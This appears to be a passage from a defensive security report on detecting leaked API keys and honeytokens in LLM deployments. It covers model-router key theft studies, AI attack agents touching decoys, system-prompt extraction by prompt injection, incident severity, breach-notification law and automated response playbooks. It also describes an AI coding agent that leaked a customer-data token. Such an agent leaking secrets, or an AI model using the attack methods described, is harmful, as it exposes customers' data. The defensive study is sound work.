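OpenRouter is now adapting the Dragos method to test providers continuously, and endpoints must pass validation before they regain ZDR status, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). As of 1 December, OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers it removed. Dragos hasn't named the three breached providers either, and they may not be the same three.

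Outsiders can't check most of the study's findings, but three companies have described incidents of their own, which makes it more credible. Together AI disclosed that one of its AI coding agents had put an access token into public code. The token gave access to a private store of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, that the company had collected for testing. An intruder downloaded the prompts and searched them for credentials. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the prompts included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. A secret scanner on the public code might have caught the token before anyone used it, whereas the decoys could only show that somebody had already read the prompts.

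At Phala, an attacker took control of a server that was running without the company's full protections, and could read requests while the server processed them. The affected period was 21 October to 8 November. The third company, Novita, reported a routing error rather than an intrusion. It sent more requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service than it intended, and others may have read or stored those requests.

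### Ten seconds from theft to use

Thieves who steal keys automatically can be much faster than the attackers in the Dragos study. In August and September 2026, a small group of honeypots run by security researcher hrbrmstr and a colleague, Glenn Thorpe, served files that appeared to contain real cloud credentials. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, supplied the credentials.

On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Within ten seconds, it made 19 requests to Bedrock for Amazon's cheapest text model, enough to try every key once. Amazon refused all the requests. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels stole a key and tried it the same way, again after ten seconds. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief may have been checking the keys before selling them, looking for free use of a language model, or finding out what else the keys gave access to.

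The post's summary says that 53 stolen keys were each tried within ten seconds of being stolen, but the text gives the number as 52 and reports the ten-second timing for only these two occasions. We therefore can't assume that all the keys were tried that quickly. Still, the two cases show that an operator who replaces keys every night may be far too late.

The Brussels case also shows that a decoy can reveal a theft that doesn't appear in other records. The machine never appeared in the honeypots' logs, and hrbrmstr still can't fully explain how it got the key, but its attempt to use the key triggered the alert.

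In one case, a separate operator used stolen decoy credentials from different network addresses than the ones used to steal them. The address in an alert may therefore belong to a rented machine or to someone who bought the key, so it doesn't necessarily identify the thief.

### Keys that passed through model routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, sent a coding agent's traffic, including decoy AWS keys, through 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Seventeen routers touched the keys. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, explains that a key counted as touched only if someone used it at Amazon after it had passed through the router. One router also used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency worth less than 50 dollars.

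All 17 were free routers, about 4% of the free ones in the study. None of the 28 paid routers used a planted key, but with so few tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same reasoning as for a test that finds no false alarms. The 4% isn't an estimate for routers in general, because most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. The study also didn't cover routers that companies run for their own staff.

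The figure may also be too low for the routers that Liu and colleagues tested. A router reads every request in plain text and can copy a key without changing anything, so the customer can't detect the copying. The experiment could identify a router only if someone later used a key that had passed through it. It also doesn't prove that the operators of all 17 routers stole the keys, because a router may pass requests on to others that the customer never sees.

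An operator can narrow down the source of a leak by sending different decoy keys along different routes. If keys sent through one router to several providers are all used, but keys sent directly to those providers are not, the router is the likely source. If keys sent to one provider are used regardless of their route, that provider is the more likely source.

In another experiment, the same group deliberately leaked a working OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups, which led to 100 million tokens of use. With the bait spread across so many places, the group could tell from the logs that people were using the key, but often not whether a router's operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain was responsible. Unlike a key to an empty account, this one also let people use a real service.

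### A vendor's test with an attack tool

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes the company's own test of whether AI-driven attackers touch decoys. Tracebit gave agents limited access to a copy of a company's AWS environment, with nine decoys among the real weaknesses. It ran a modified version of ARTEX 59 times with six language models, and the agents touched at least one decoy in every run.

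The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the six models, and the fastest median was 1 minute 31 seconds. GPT-6 Astra had the slowest median, at 12 minutes 36 seconds, and never reached an objective, meaning access or data that the attacker was after. Agents using GLM-5.3 were the most successful, reaching an objective in five of nine runs. Their median time to the first touch was under three minutes, and their median time to an objective was about 48 minutes.

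Those 45 minutes seem ample for a response, but an ordinary decoy key might leave less time even if its alert came just as early, because the traps in this test were also designed to mislead the agents. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without the traps and in 11 of 59 with them. Tracebit sells such traps and chose where to put them, and it counted contact with any decoy, not only attempts to use a key. The test is good evidence that an agent that explores widely will find decoys planted in its path, but it doesn't show how often a real attacker would touch one in a much larger company's account.

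### What an operator can conclude from silence

A decoy credential alerts its owner only if a thief takes it and tries it, and the notice then reaches the owner. Suppose the chances of these three steps in a given theft are 80%, 50% and 95%. The chance of an alert is then 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 38%, so most thefts would go unnoticed.

Silence is still some evidence of safety. If p is the probability of a theft before the shop considers its decoys, and d is the chance that a theft would have set off an alarm, then

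probability of theft after silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 10% and d = 38%, silence from the decoys lowers the probability of a theft from 10% to about 6.4%. If the decoys would catch 90% of thefts, it falls to 1.1%. Nobody knows d for thefts from a model's provider. The Dragos and router studies found thefts because someone used the bait, so they would have missed any thieves who didn't. This also limits the finding that attackers copied every request during certain periods in October. Dragos presumably identified those periods from the keys the attackers used, and the attackers may have copied other requests without trying anything in them.

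The honeypots come closer to measuring d because they usually record a theft even if nobody uses the key. If researchers reported whether and when someone tried each stolen key, they could calculate the share that led to an alarm. That share would apply to thieves who search websites for keys, but someone who steals prompts may want something else. For example, a competitor who wants the shop's instructions or its customers' addresses has no need to try a key.

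Thieves may also wait before using a credential. The uses that Dragos and hrbrmstr observed began seconds to hours after a theft, and links sometimes attracted visitors weeks or months later. The date of an alert therefore gives only the latest time the theft could have happened. An expired decoy may raise no alarm, so the shop would have to keep its decoys working for much longer than it keeps ordinary logs. It would also have to keep its record of where it planted them for that long.

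Some thieves may recognise decoys and leave them alone. hrbrmstr's claim that a thief can't tell a decoy key from a real one seems too confident. Each raid on the honeypots began with a request that hrbrmstr describes as a check for decoys, although the thief then took the decoys anyway. An attacking agent also recognised most honeypots when its prompt contained clues. A realistic format helps only until the thief tries the key, because Amazon's refusals in hrbrmstr's case included a policy name ending in "DenyAll". Trying the key sets off the first alarm, but a thief who reads the refusal may avoid other keys from the same account. The shop would do better to spread its decoys over several accounts with unrelated names.

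## When does a detection count as a security incident, and who must be told?

A gateway that finds a marker string in an answer can't distinguish a thief extracting the prompt from an engineer testing the assistant, so it can only raise an alert. Someone has to judge whether the alert points to a security incident, how serious the incident is, and whether the shop must tell a regulator or its customers. The shop should settle its criteria in advance, because some legal deadlines are only a few days and one is 24 hours.

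### Event, alert and incident

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Their guide is Revision 3 of SP 800-61, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Every answer from the shop's assistant is therefore an event. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. Breaking a law or security policy, or an imminent threat of doing so, is also an incident.

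An alert is a detector's notice about an event, and it may be wrong. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to declare an incident only when the facts meet preset criteria, and to take known false positives into account.

Because the definition includes the word "imminently", a live key in an answer that the gateway withheld can still be an incident, since the key is still in the context and the next customer may extract it. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes an engineer's test that prints the system prompt, even though the detection was correct. When a customer extracts a harmless prompt, that is an incident if the shop's own policy classes the prompt as confidential, but not if the shop has published it.

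OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) uses a wider definition that covers any event where an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy with no attacker or leak involved. The guide also omits "without lawful authority" from its version of the NIST definition.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts security incidents into five categories: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. If an outsider extracts a key by prompt injection, the incident fits two categories, because the framework classes data leakage as a data incident and prompt injection as a deployment incident. The shop could record both categories to show what it lost and how.

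Under all three documents, someone must judge whether a detection is an incident, and a live key that reached a stranger would qualify. The documents differ mainly on failures that expose nothing. OWASP counts an invented refund policy as an incident, while under NIST's definition it would have to break a policy or damage the integrity of information. NIST's definition seems better for leak detectors, because language models produce unintended answers all the time and few threaten anyone's data.

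Someone also needs the authority to declare an incident. In the Coalition's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, an AI engineer does the work, and the legal and communications teams are informed. It makes sense to tell the lawyers immediately because they have to work out which deadlines apply.

### What decides the severity

A used decoy or a match with the shop's own list of secrets is strong evidence of a leak, but a string that only looks like a secret is weak evidence. OWASP's incident guide includes a sample rule that blocks the answer and replaces credentials whenever the output matches a secret pattern. Blocking is reasonable, but the match doesn't show which credential leaked, if any did. If the assistant quoted the placeholder key from Amazon's manual, an operator following the rule literally would replace its own keys.

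The shop also has to know whether the answer reached anyone. The gateway's settings don't always show this, because a blocking rule can act too late on a streamed answer. The shop should record exactly what left the gateway, including tool-call arguments and image addresses. Even if the gateway withheld everything, a live key in the answer had probably already reached the company that runs the model.

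Who received the answer matters too. An engineer who already has access to the courier's system learns nothing new from the courier key, but the chat history now holds another copy of it. A customer is an outsider, and anyone could read an answer on a public page.

The damage also depends on what the secret gives access to. The courier key gives access to the names and addresses of everyone with a parcel, while an Amazon key identifier gives no access without its secret part. An expired key no longer works, but it shows that somebody put a key where the model could read it, and the new key may be there too.

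The last consideration is whether anyone has used the secret. The service that issued it may have a log of requests. An empty log is reassuring only if logging was on for the whole period since the leak, and even then someone may have taken the secret to use later.

To combine such answers, OWASP scores each kind of impact from 1 to 4 and takes the highest score, so that averaging doesn't hide a severe effect. An incident with a functional impact of 2 and a data impact of 4 is therefore critical. The score measures only how bad the incident would be, so a string that would open the payment system if it were real gets a 4, even if it is probably an order code. The shop should record its confidence separately. *Input threats*, a page from a different OWASP guide, recommends choosing a response by confidence as well as by type of threat and potential impact.

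Nelson and colleagues also include recoverability as a factor. The shop can replace a leaked courier key in minutes, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address to a stranger. A small leak of personal data can therefore be more serious than the leak of a key that nobody has used.

The table below is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. The last column shows whether a person should confirm the match before the first action.

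| Case | Severity | First action | Must a person confirm first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder from a manual | none | count it and ignore it | no |
| Secret-shaped string that matches no known secret, masked in the answer | low for now | keep it masked and find out whether it is real | yes, before any further step |
| Marker string in a blocked answer | low | save the conversation for review | no |
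| Marker string in a delivered answer | medium | check what else left the context | yes |
| Live key in a blocked answer | medium | remove the key from the context and plan its replacement | no |
| Live key in a delivered answer | high, or critical if it opens customer data or payments | revoke the key | no |
| Another customer's details in a delivered answer | high | restrict the source of the details | yes |
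| Decoy credential used from an unknown outside address | high | open an incident and look up where the decoy was | no |
| Live key used by a stranger | critical | revoke the key and check what the stranger did | no |

A blocked marker string is still worth reviewing, because someone got the model to reveal hidden text and only the gateway stopped it. The same person may try again in a way the gateway misses. The decoy ranks much higher, although it grants no access, because someone has read the place where it was stored and may have taken real secrets from there. The address matters because the shop's own scanner may be testing the keys it finds.

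*Input threats* recommends automatic containment for critical incidents, immediate human review for high-severity ones and a queue for the rest. The table makes an exception for a live key that has been delivered, which the shop should revoke without waiting for a person even when the severity is only high. In the honeypot cases, thieves tried stolen keys after ten seconds, sooner than a reviewer could act. But to trigger automatic revocation, the key must match an entry in the list of known secrets, not just a pattern.

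Severity can change within minutes. A case involving a string that looks like a secret moves from low to at least medium if the issuer accepts the string as a working key, and to high if the customer has already seen it.

### One incident from many alerts

A single leak can set off many alerts. If a customer gets the assistant to recite its prompt 12 times, and the prompt contains both a marker string and a real key, the gateway may raise 24 alerts about one incident. In the Dragos study, attackers used a couple of hundred decoy keys in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. A team that opened a case for each request would have more cases than it could investigate.

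Nelson and colleagues recommend sending logs to a small number of central servers and using software to connect related records. Such software is usually called SIEM, for security information and event management. The Coalition recommends logging a session identifier with each request so that investigators can link what happened in different systems. For leaks, the most useful thing to group by is the secret itself, or the place where the shop planted the honeytoken:

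```
if alert.is_honeytoken:
    group = registry[alert.string]         # where it was planted
else:
    group = keyed_hash(alert.secret)       # never the readable secret

incident = find_or_open(group)
incident.add(alert)
if severity_rises(incident) or new_recipient(alert):
    notify_person(incident)
```

The keyed hash keeps the plaintext secret out of the incident record, which many people may be able to open. Several markers can be planted in the same place, so the registry should store one consistent name for that place.

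Grouping alerts can hide a second thief who uses the same key, so the software should count the separate sessions and network addresses in each group and notify a person when a new one appears. If one marker string turns up in 40 customers' conversations within an hour, the cause may be a coordinated attack or a fault that makes the assistant recite its prompt to everyone, and either is more serious than one customer probing out of curiosity. A late alert should reopen the old incident instead of starting a new one, since someone may use a stolen decoy weeks after the theft.

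### When several detectors agree

A second alert about the same answer makes a leak more likely. An alert from one detector multiplies the odds of a leak by that detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. In Chauhan and Revankar's test, this ratio was 0.55/0.08, or about 6.9, for the output sanitizer and 0.60/0.15, or 4, for the input filter. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, alerts from both multiply the odds by 27.5.

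If ten in a million answers contained a leak, alarms from both detectors would raise the chance that an answer contains one from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,600. The sanitizer's alarm alone would raise it to 1 in 14,500. An answer that both detectors flag should be reviewed first, but agreement between two weak detectors isn't enough to declare an incident.

The calculation also exaggerates the effect if the detectors often make the same mistakes. Amazon's placeholder key fits the Amazon pattern and exceeds a low randomness limit, because both checks examine the same string. Signals from different places are much better evidence. If a marker string from an order note appears in an answer sent at 14:00, and someone tries the decoy key from the same note at 14:05, the shop can be almost certain that the recipient of that answer is using what they received.

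Agreement between detectors should raise the severity, but the shop shouldn't wait for it before acting. The rates from the same test imply that only about 8% of the attacks triggered both the canary text detector and the input filter, so an operator who acted only when both did would have missed about 92%.

*Input threats* goes further and states that no single source of signals is sufficient to detect incidents. That is good advice for designing a monitoring system, because each detector misses some leaks, but it is too strict as a rule for declaring an incident, because a live key in a delivered answer is enough to declare one.

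### Who must be told

Four laws show how widely notification duties vary. Their deadlines start at different moments, and a single incident can fall under several laws or none.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | organisations that control personal data | a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
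| NIS2, Article 23 | mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | a significant incident | early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| US SEC rule | companies that file reports with the SEC | a material cybersecurity incident | four business days after deciding that it is material |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk AI systems | a serious incident | usually 15 days at most after becoming aware |

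Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a breach includes accidental disclosure, so an answer containing another customer's address can count even if nobody attacked the assistant. An API key isn't normally personal data, but a stranger who uses the courier key to look up parcels will see names and addresses, and the shop then has a personal data breach. The shop can send its regulator the details in stages, so it must still meet the deadline if its investigation is unfinished. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 requires the shop to tell them as well.

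NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, which each member state turns into national law. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A shop that sells only its own goods probably isn't covered, but an online marketplace may be. The courier may be too, because the directive lists postal and courier services. If the shop leaks the courier's key, the courier may have a duty to report that the shop doesn't. The courier can't meet a 24-hour deadline if the shop waits three days to tell it about the leak.

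Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, companies that sell shares to the US public must report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule's definition of an incident includes a series of related occurrences, so a company can't avoid reporting by treating each leaked answer separately. Grouping related alerts well helps the company decide whether it has to report.

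If a company becomes aware of a personal data breach at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline is 6 p.m. on Monday. An early warning under NIS2 would be due by Saturday evening. If the company decides on the same Friday that the incident is material, it has until the following Thursday to tell investors, assuming no public holidays.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will rarely apply to leaked prompts and keys. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act shortens the 15-day reporting deadline to ten days for a death and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. The duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that judge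 job applicants, but not normally an ordinary customer-service assistant. A leak of applicants' files might count as a breach of fundamental rights.

All 50 US states also have their own breach notification laws, according to the Coalition, and separate rules cover health data, banks and critical infrastructure. Contracts can add further notification duties. Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whom to notify and when, because new laws appear frequently.

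### What the EU's Digital Omnibus changes

The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to have much practical effect before those dates.

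The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office will receive reports of serious incidents, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission planned to publish guidance on these reports in 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

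The part on data protection isn't law yet. The Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours, but Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* notes that the 72-hour rule still applies. The proposal would also require organisations to notify the regulator only if a breach is likely to cause a high risk to people. At present they must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains. The higher threshold could matter more to the shop than the extra day, because the shop would no longer have to report many small leaks. The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

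The Commission also wanted a single EU website where companies could report an incident once for several laws. LexBlog (2025) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it after a trial. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and prefer one entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that they want more uniform rules for cross-border incidents. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has a position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, companies should plan for a 72-hour deadline and the current threshold.

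### Does a honeytoken match have to be reported?

A honeytoken match alone rarely creates a duty to report. A random marker string isn't personal data, and a decoy credential only gives access to an empty account. Disclosing either one harms no customers, disrupts no service and would be of little interest to investors.

If a honeytoken from an order note appears in an answer, the name and address in the same note may be there too. The shop should check the full answer, the passages the application retrieved, and the rest of the conversation. If the answer contains only the honeytoken, the shop can record the event and close it. If the answer also contains someone's address, the shop has to assess the risk to that person.

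Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A matched marker string alone usually doesn't provide that certainty, so the shop has a short time to investigate before the 72-hour notification period begins. Leaving the alert unread doesn't extend that time, because the authorities expect a prompt investigation.

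Decoys can also give the shop a rough estimate of how much a thief took, which it might not otherwise have. Article 33 requires the shop to report the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. Suppose the shop put a different decoy key in one of every 100 order notes, chosen at random, and a thief who copied some of the notes tries three of the keys. The shop can estimate that the thief took about 300 notes, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 880. The real number could be higher, because the thief may not have tried every key. The estimate also assumes that the thief took notes without regard to their content.

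This matters most when the theft happened at another company. The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for the shop, such as its model provider, to tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. A provider that hasn't noticed the theft, like the three in the Dragos study, can't do that. If someone uses a decoy that the shop sent only to its provider, the shop should tell the provider and ask which requests the intruder could read. The shop should also start its own assessment without waiting for a reply, because it sent real customers' messages to the same provider.

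## What should happen automatically after a detection, and what remains for people?

When the gateway finds the courier key in an answer, software can withhold the answer, suspend the session and replace the key before anyone has read the alert. People still have to work out how the key got into the context, whether it leaked earlier and how to keep it from leaking again. Some steps that software can take quickly are hard to undo, so the shop has to decide in advance which of them need a person's approval.

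### One leaked key from start to finish

Suppose a developer pasted the courier key into the system prompt a few weeks ago, although the lookup software has its own copy. On a Friday afternoon, a customer gets the assistant to repeat its system prompt. The gateway detects the key by comparing the answer with the shop's secrets. Because it holds back the end of a streamed answer, none of the key reaches the customer. The times below are illustrative.

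| Time | Step | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.1 | stop the answer and show the customer a neutral message | gateway |
| 14:02:07.2 | send an event to the monitoring system | gateway |
| 14:02:08 | open an incident and start the playbook for a live key in a blocked answer | monitoring system |
| 14:02:09 | copy the conversation, context and tool calls to a restricted store | playbook |
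| 14:02:10 | suspend the session and its access to tools | playbook |
| 14:02:11 | call the engineer on duty | playbook |
| 14:02:12 | get a new key from the courier and give it to the lookup software | playbook |
| 14:02:25 | look up a test parcel with the new key | playbook |
| 14:02:30 | deactivate the old key and confirm that the courier refuses it | playbook |
| 14:08 | acknowledge the call and read the incident | engineer |
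| 14:40 | delete the old key, after checking that nothing else uses it | engineer |

The playbook saves the evidence before it suspends the session. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft, in its advice on AI incidents, recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. These recommendations rarely conflict here, because the gateway has already stopped the answer and the copy takes about a second. The copy has to come first when containment would destroy evidence. For assistants that remember past conversations, for example, the Coalition's containment measures include purging the conversation history. If the copy fails, the playbook should record the failure and suspend the session anyway.

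The playbook also gets the new key working before it deactivates the old one, so no parcel lookup fails. *Exposed AWS Access Keys*, a set of personal study notes, suggests disabling a key promptly if it can read and change sensitive data, and replacing it first if it only reads data meant for the public. The courier key gives access to customers' addresses, so that rule would favour deactivating it first. But the key has been in the prompt for weeks and the customer didn't receive it, so leaving it active for another 20 seconds adds very little risk.

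If the answer reached the customer, the playbook should deactivate the key immediately and let lookups fail until the new key works. At a million answers a day, the assistant gives about 12 a second, so a 30-second gap would affect at most about 350 answers.

Deactivation comes before deletion because the shop can reverse it. According to AWS's *Delete access keys for the root user*, the owner of a deactivated key can reactivate it without changing either of its two parts. If deactivation breaks a forgotten program, the engineer can turn the old key back on for an hour while fixing it, though this would be a bad idea if a stranger had the key.

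The monitoring system has to act on the event as soon as it arrives. Many monitoring rules instead run on a schedule, which is fast enough for calling an engineer but too slow for disabling a key that a stranger already has. Elastic's *AWS IAM CompromisedKeyQuarantine Policy Attached to User*, for example, describes a rule that runs every five minutes, which adds an average delay of two and a half minutes. *AWS Security Digest #260* mentions experiments in which AI agents took about a minute to steal data using a leaked AWS key.

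Even revoking a key within seconds can be too late. *Leaked and Still Live*, by TruffleHog's maker Truffle Security, describes a workflow that revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after it was put in a repository, faster than any automated scraper the company observed. That would still have been too slow for the honeypot thieves who tried their keys after ten seconds. Withholding the model's answer is therefore the most valuable automatic step, and replacing the key is a backup.

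### What the event should contain

The gateway's event can be very short:

```
{
  "time":        "2026-12-04T14:02:07.112Z",
  "session":     "48213",
  "detector":    "known-secret comparison",
  "rule":        "courier-key",
  "token_id":    "courier-key-02",
  "delivery":    "stopped after 212 characters, key withheld",
  "secret_hmac": "5be1c0a47d..."
}
```

The session number identifies the session the playbook should suspend, and the delivery status determines whether it replaces or deactivates the key first. The token identifier is the secret's name in the shop's list. A string that only looks like a key has no name there, so it can't cause the playbook to revoke anything. For a honeytoken, the identifier can be used to find the record of where the shop planted it.

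The event contains a keyed hash instead of the secret, as the incident record does. With an ordinary hash, anyone who could read the event could work out a short password by hashing likely passwords until one matched. An ordinary hash would protect a long random key almost as well as a keyed hash does.

A March 2026 incident at LiteLLM shows how a security check can expose API keys when it records more than it needs. While the gateway handles a request, it keeps the request's headers, including the Authorization header, which can carry an API key. Some operators had written their own checks, which could return the whole request instead of only a verdict. LiteLLM logged whatever a check returned without removing the headers. The keys could then appear in plain text in spending logs, which administrators could open, and in traces, which anyone with access to the operator's monitoring tools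 could read.

LiteLLM rated the incident as high severity and gave its duration as unknown. It told operators to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later, check which logs they had kept from the affected period, replace any credentials that might be in them, and limit who can read such logs. The bug did not let anyone bypass a login, so the exposure was limited to people who could already see the logs, though that can be a lot of people at a large company.

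LiteLLM's logging code should have removed the headers but lacked the code to do so for this path. It is safer to build the event from a short list of permitted fields than to copy everything and delete what looks dangerous, because the list excludes any field that nobody thought about.

Investigators still need the full text. A model may not give the same answer twice, so the Coalition recommends keeping the prompts, the settings and the raw output. But the raw output contains the key, so it belongs in the restricted store, with few readers and a deletion date. Microsoft warns that minimal logging and short retention protect users but leave less evidence, and it advises organisations to decide how to balance the two before an incident. The shop could keep full conversations for a few weeks, and longer only if they caused an alert.

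### Playbooks that software can run

Many security teams write their playbooks for people to read. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from the standards organisation OASIS, defines a format for playbooks that software can also carry out. A CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) playbook is a file that lists steps and the connections between them. A step can run commands, start another playbook, run several branches at once, or choose the next step by testing a condition.

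In simplified form, the step that deactivates the courier key could look like this:

```
"deactivate-old-key": {
  "type": "action",
  "commands": [{ "type": "http-api",
                 "command": "/keys/courier-key-02/deactivate" }],
  "agent": "courier-account",
  "timeout": 10000,
  "on_success": "confirm-refusal",
  "on_failure": "ask-engineer"
}
```

The timeout is in milliseconds. If the courier doesn't respond within ten seconds, the playbook moves to "ask-engineer". That step's command can have the type "manual", which means a person carries it out, so a single playbook can contain both automatic and human steps.

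The format also distinguishes mitigation, which limits the damage temporarily, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Operators usually reverse the mitigation after the fix. The shop mitigates by suspending the session, so its playbook needs a step that lifts the suspension. Otherwise, a harmless customer could stay locked out until somebody noticed.

The outcome of a playbook can also depend on how a program runs its steps. SOARCA, an open-source program for CACAO playbooks, carries out the commands in a step in order and stops at the first failure, according to COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*. If the shop put "deactivate the key" and "call the engineer" in one step, a failed deactivation would prevent the call when the engineer was needed most. Calling the engineer should be a separate, earlier step. SOARCA also leaves undefined variables as they are, so if a variable name is misspelled,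 the courier could receive a request to deactivate a key that doesn't exist.

The Coalition for Secure AI publishes sample playbooks, including one for prompt injection that branches according to where the injected text came from. If it came from the user, the playbook suspends the session and asks a person to review the conversation. If it came from a retrieved document, the playbook filters the document or lowers its ranking. If it came from an AI agent's configuration, the playbook takes that agent offline. All three branches then alert the security team and record the incident.

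The other sample covers an outsider who tricks a server into revealing its cloud credentials, as in the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One. Its steps are to isolate the server, disable the keys, alert the security team, remove excessive permissions, check the storage logs for stolen data, and then notify regulators and customers.

The shop would need parts of both, because the injection playbook has no step for replacing a key and the credential playbook has none for suspending a chat. It would also have to add the actual commands. Software can't run the two samples as they stand, because they describe their actions only in words and use a "decision" step that isn't among CACAO's step types. The credential sample also goes straight from checking the logs to notifying regulators, so the shop should add a step in which somebody decides whether the law requires notification. OASIS expects most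 shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can use them.

### Which steps need a person's approval

Software should act alone when a mistake would be easy to undo and would affect few people. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the harm that the shop avoids by acting immediately, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting without a person is better when pL > (1 − p)C, or

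p > C / (C + L).

If suspending a harmless session does 1 unit of harm and leaving a thief in the session does 20, the shop should suspend the session when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. For a match with the shop's own list of secrets, p is well above that threshold. In the earlier example with ten leaks in a million answers, only about one in 1,900 alarms from the most sensitive detection system was real, so the shop shouldn't suspend a session for each of them.

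| Action | Can the shop undo it? | People affected | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer | yes | one customer | software |
| Suspend a session and its tools | yes | one customer | software |
| Take one suspect document out of retrieval | yes | the few customers who need it | software |
| Replace a key, then deactivate the old one | yes | nobody, if the new key works | software |
| Deactivate a delivered key before replacing it | yes | every customer, briefly | software, if the key is on the shop's list |
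| Delete a deactivated key | no | anyone whose program still uses it | person |
| Block a customer's account | yes | one customer, for longer | person |
| Block a network address | yes | possibly a whole office | person |
| Switch off the assistant | yes | every customer | person |
| Delete logs or conversations | no | customers and investigators | person |
| Notify regulators or customers | no | possibly thousands | person |

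Some services offer only permanent revocation. Even then, if a key on the shop's list has reached a stranger, software should revoke it without asking, because replacing a key does far less harm than a stolen customer list. Truffle Security acknowledges that revoking a production token affects the systems that use it, but considers a live token in public worse "by every measure". This is right for keys that the shop can replace in a minute. For a key built into thousands of devices, somebody should work out what revoking it would disrupt well before an alarm occurs.

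A request for approval also needs a time limit. If the engineer on duty doesn't answer within ten minutes, the playbook should call someone else. If leaks continue in the meantime, it could switch off parcel lookups and leave the rest of the assistant running.

### Alarms that an outsider triggers on purpose

Automatic responses create a new risk because outsiders can trigger them deliberately. A malicious instruction in a document that the assistant retrieves for many people could get all their sessions suspended. Someone might also try to get the shared courier key disabled so that nobody can look up a parcel, or set off hundreds of false alarms to hide a real theft.

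The shop can limit the first kind of abuse by removing the cause. If 30 suspended sessions all retrieved the same order note, the note is probably responsible. The playbook should remove the note and restore the sessions, as the Coalition's separate branch for retrieved documents suggests. A suspension should also end automatically after a while, and the customer should be able to reach a human employee in the meantime.

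Requiring a match with the list of known secrets protects the shared key, because an outsider can easily invent a string that looks like a courier key but can't invent the real one. Anyone who makes the real key appear has either extracted it from the context or already had a copy, and the shop should replace it in both cases. Keeping the new key out of the context prevents the trick from working again. If the playbook replaces the old key before deactivating it, customers don't notice anything.

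Marker strings need a weaker response because anyone who has seen one can make it appear as often as they like. A match should at most suspend the session. If the customer's message contained the string, the gateway shouldn't suspend anything.

Using separate keys for separate tasks also reduces the damage from disabling one. If the shop's returns desk and its parcel assistant use different courier keys, disabling one key leaves the other working. In December 2026, AWS previewed identities for individual AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. With these identities, an operator could suspend one agent without disabling a key that all of its agents share.

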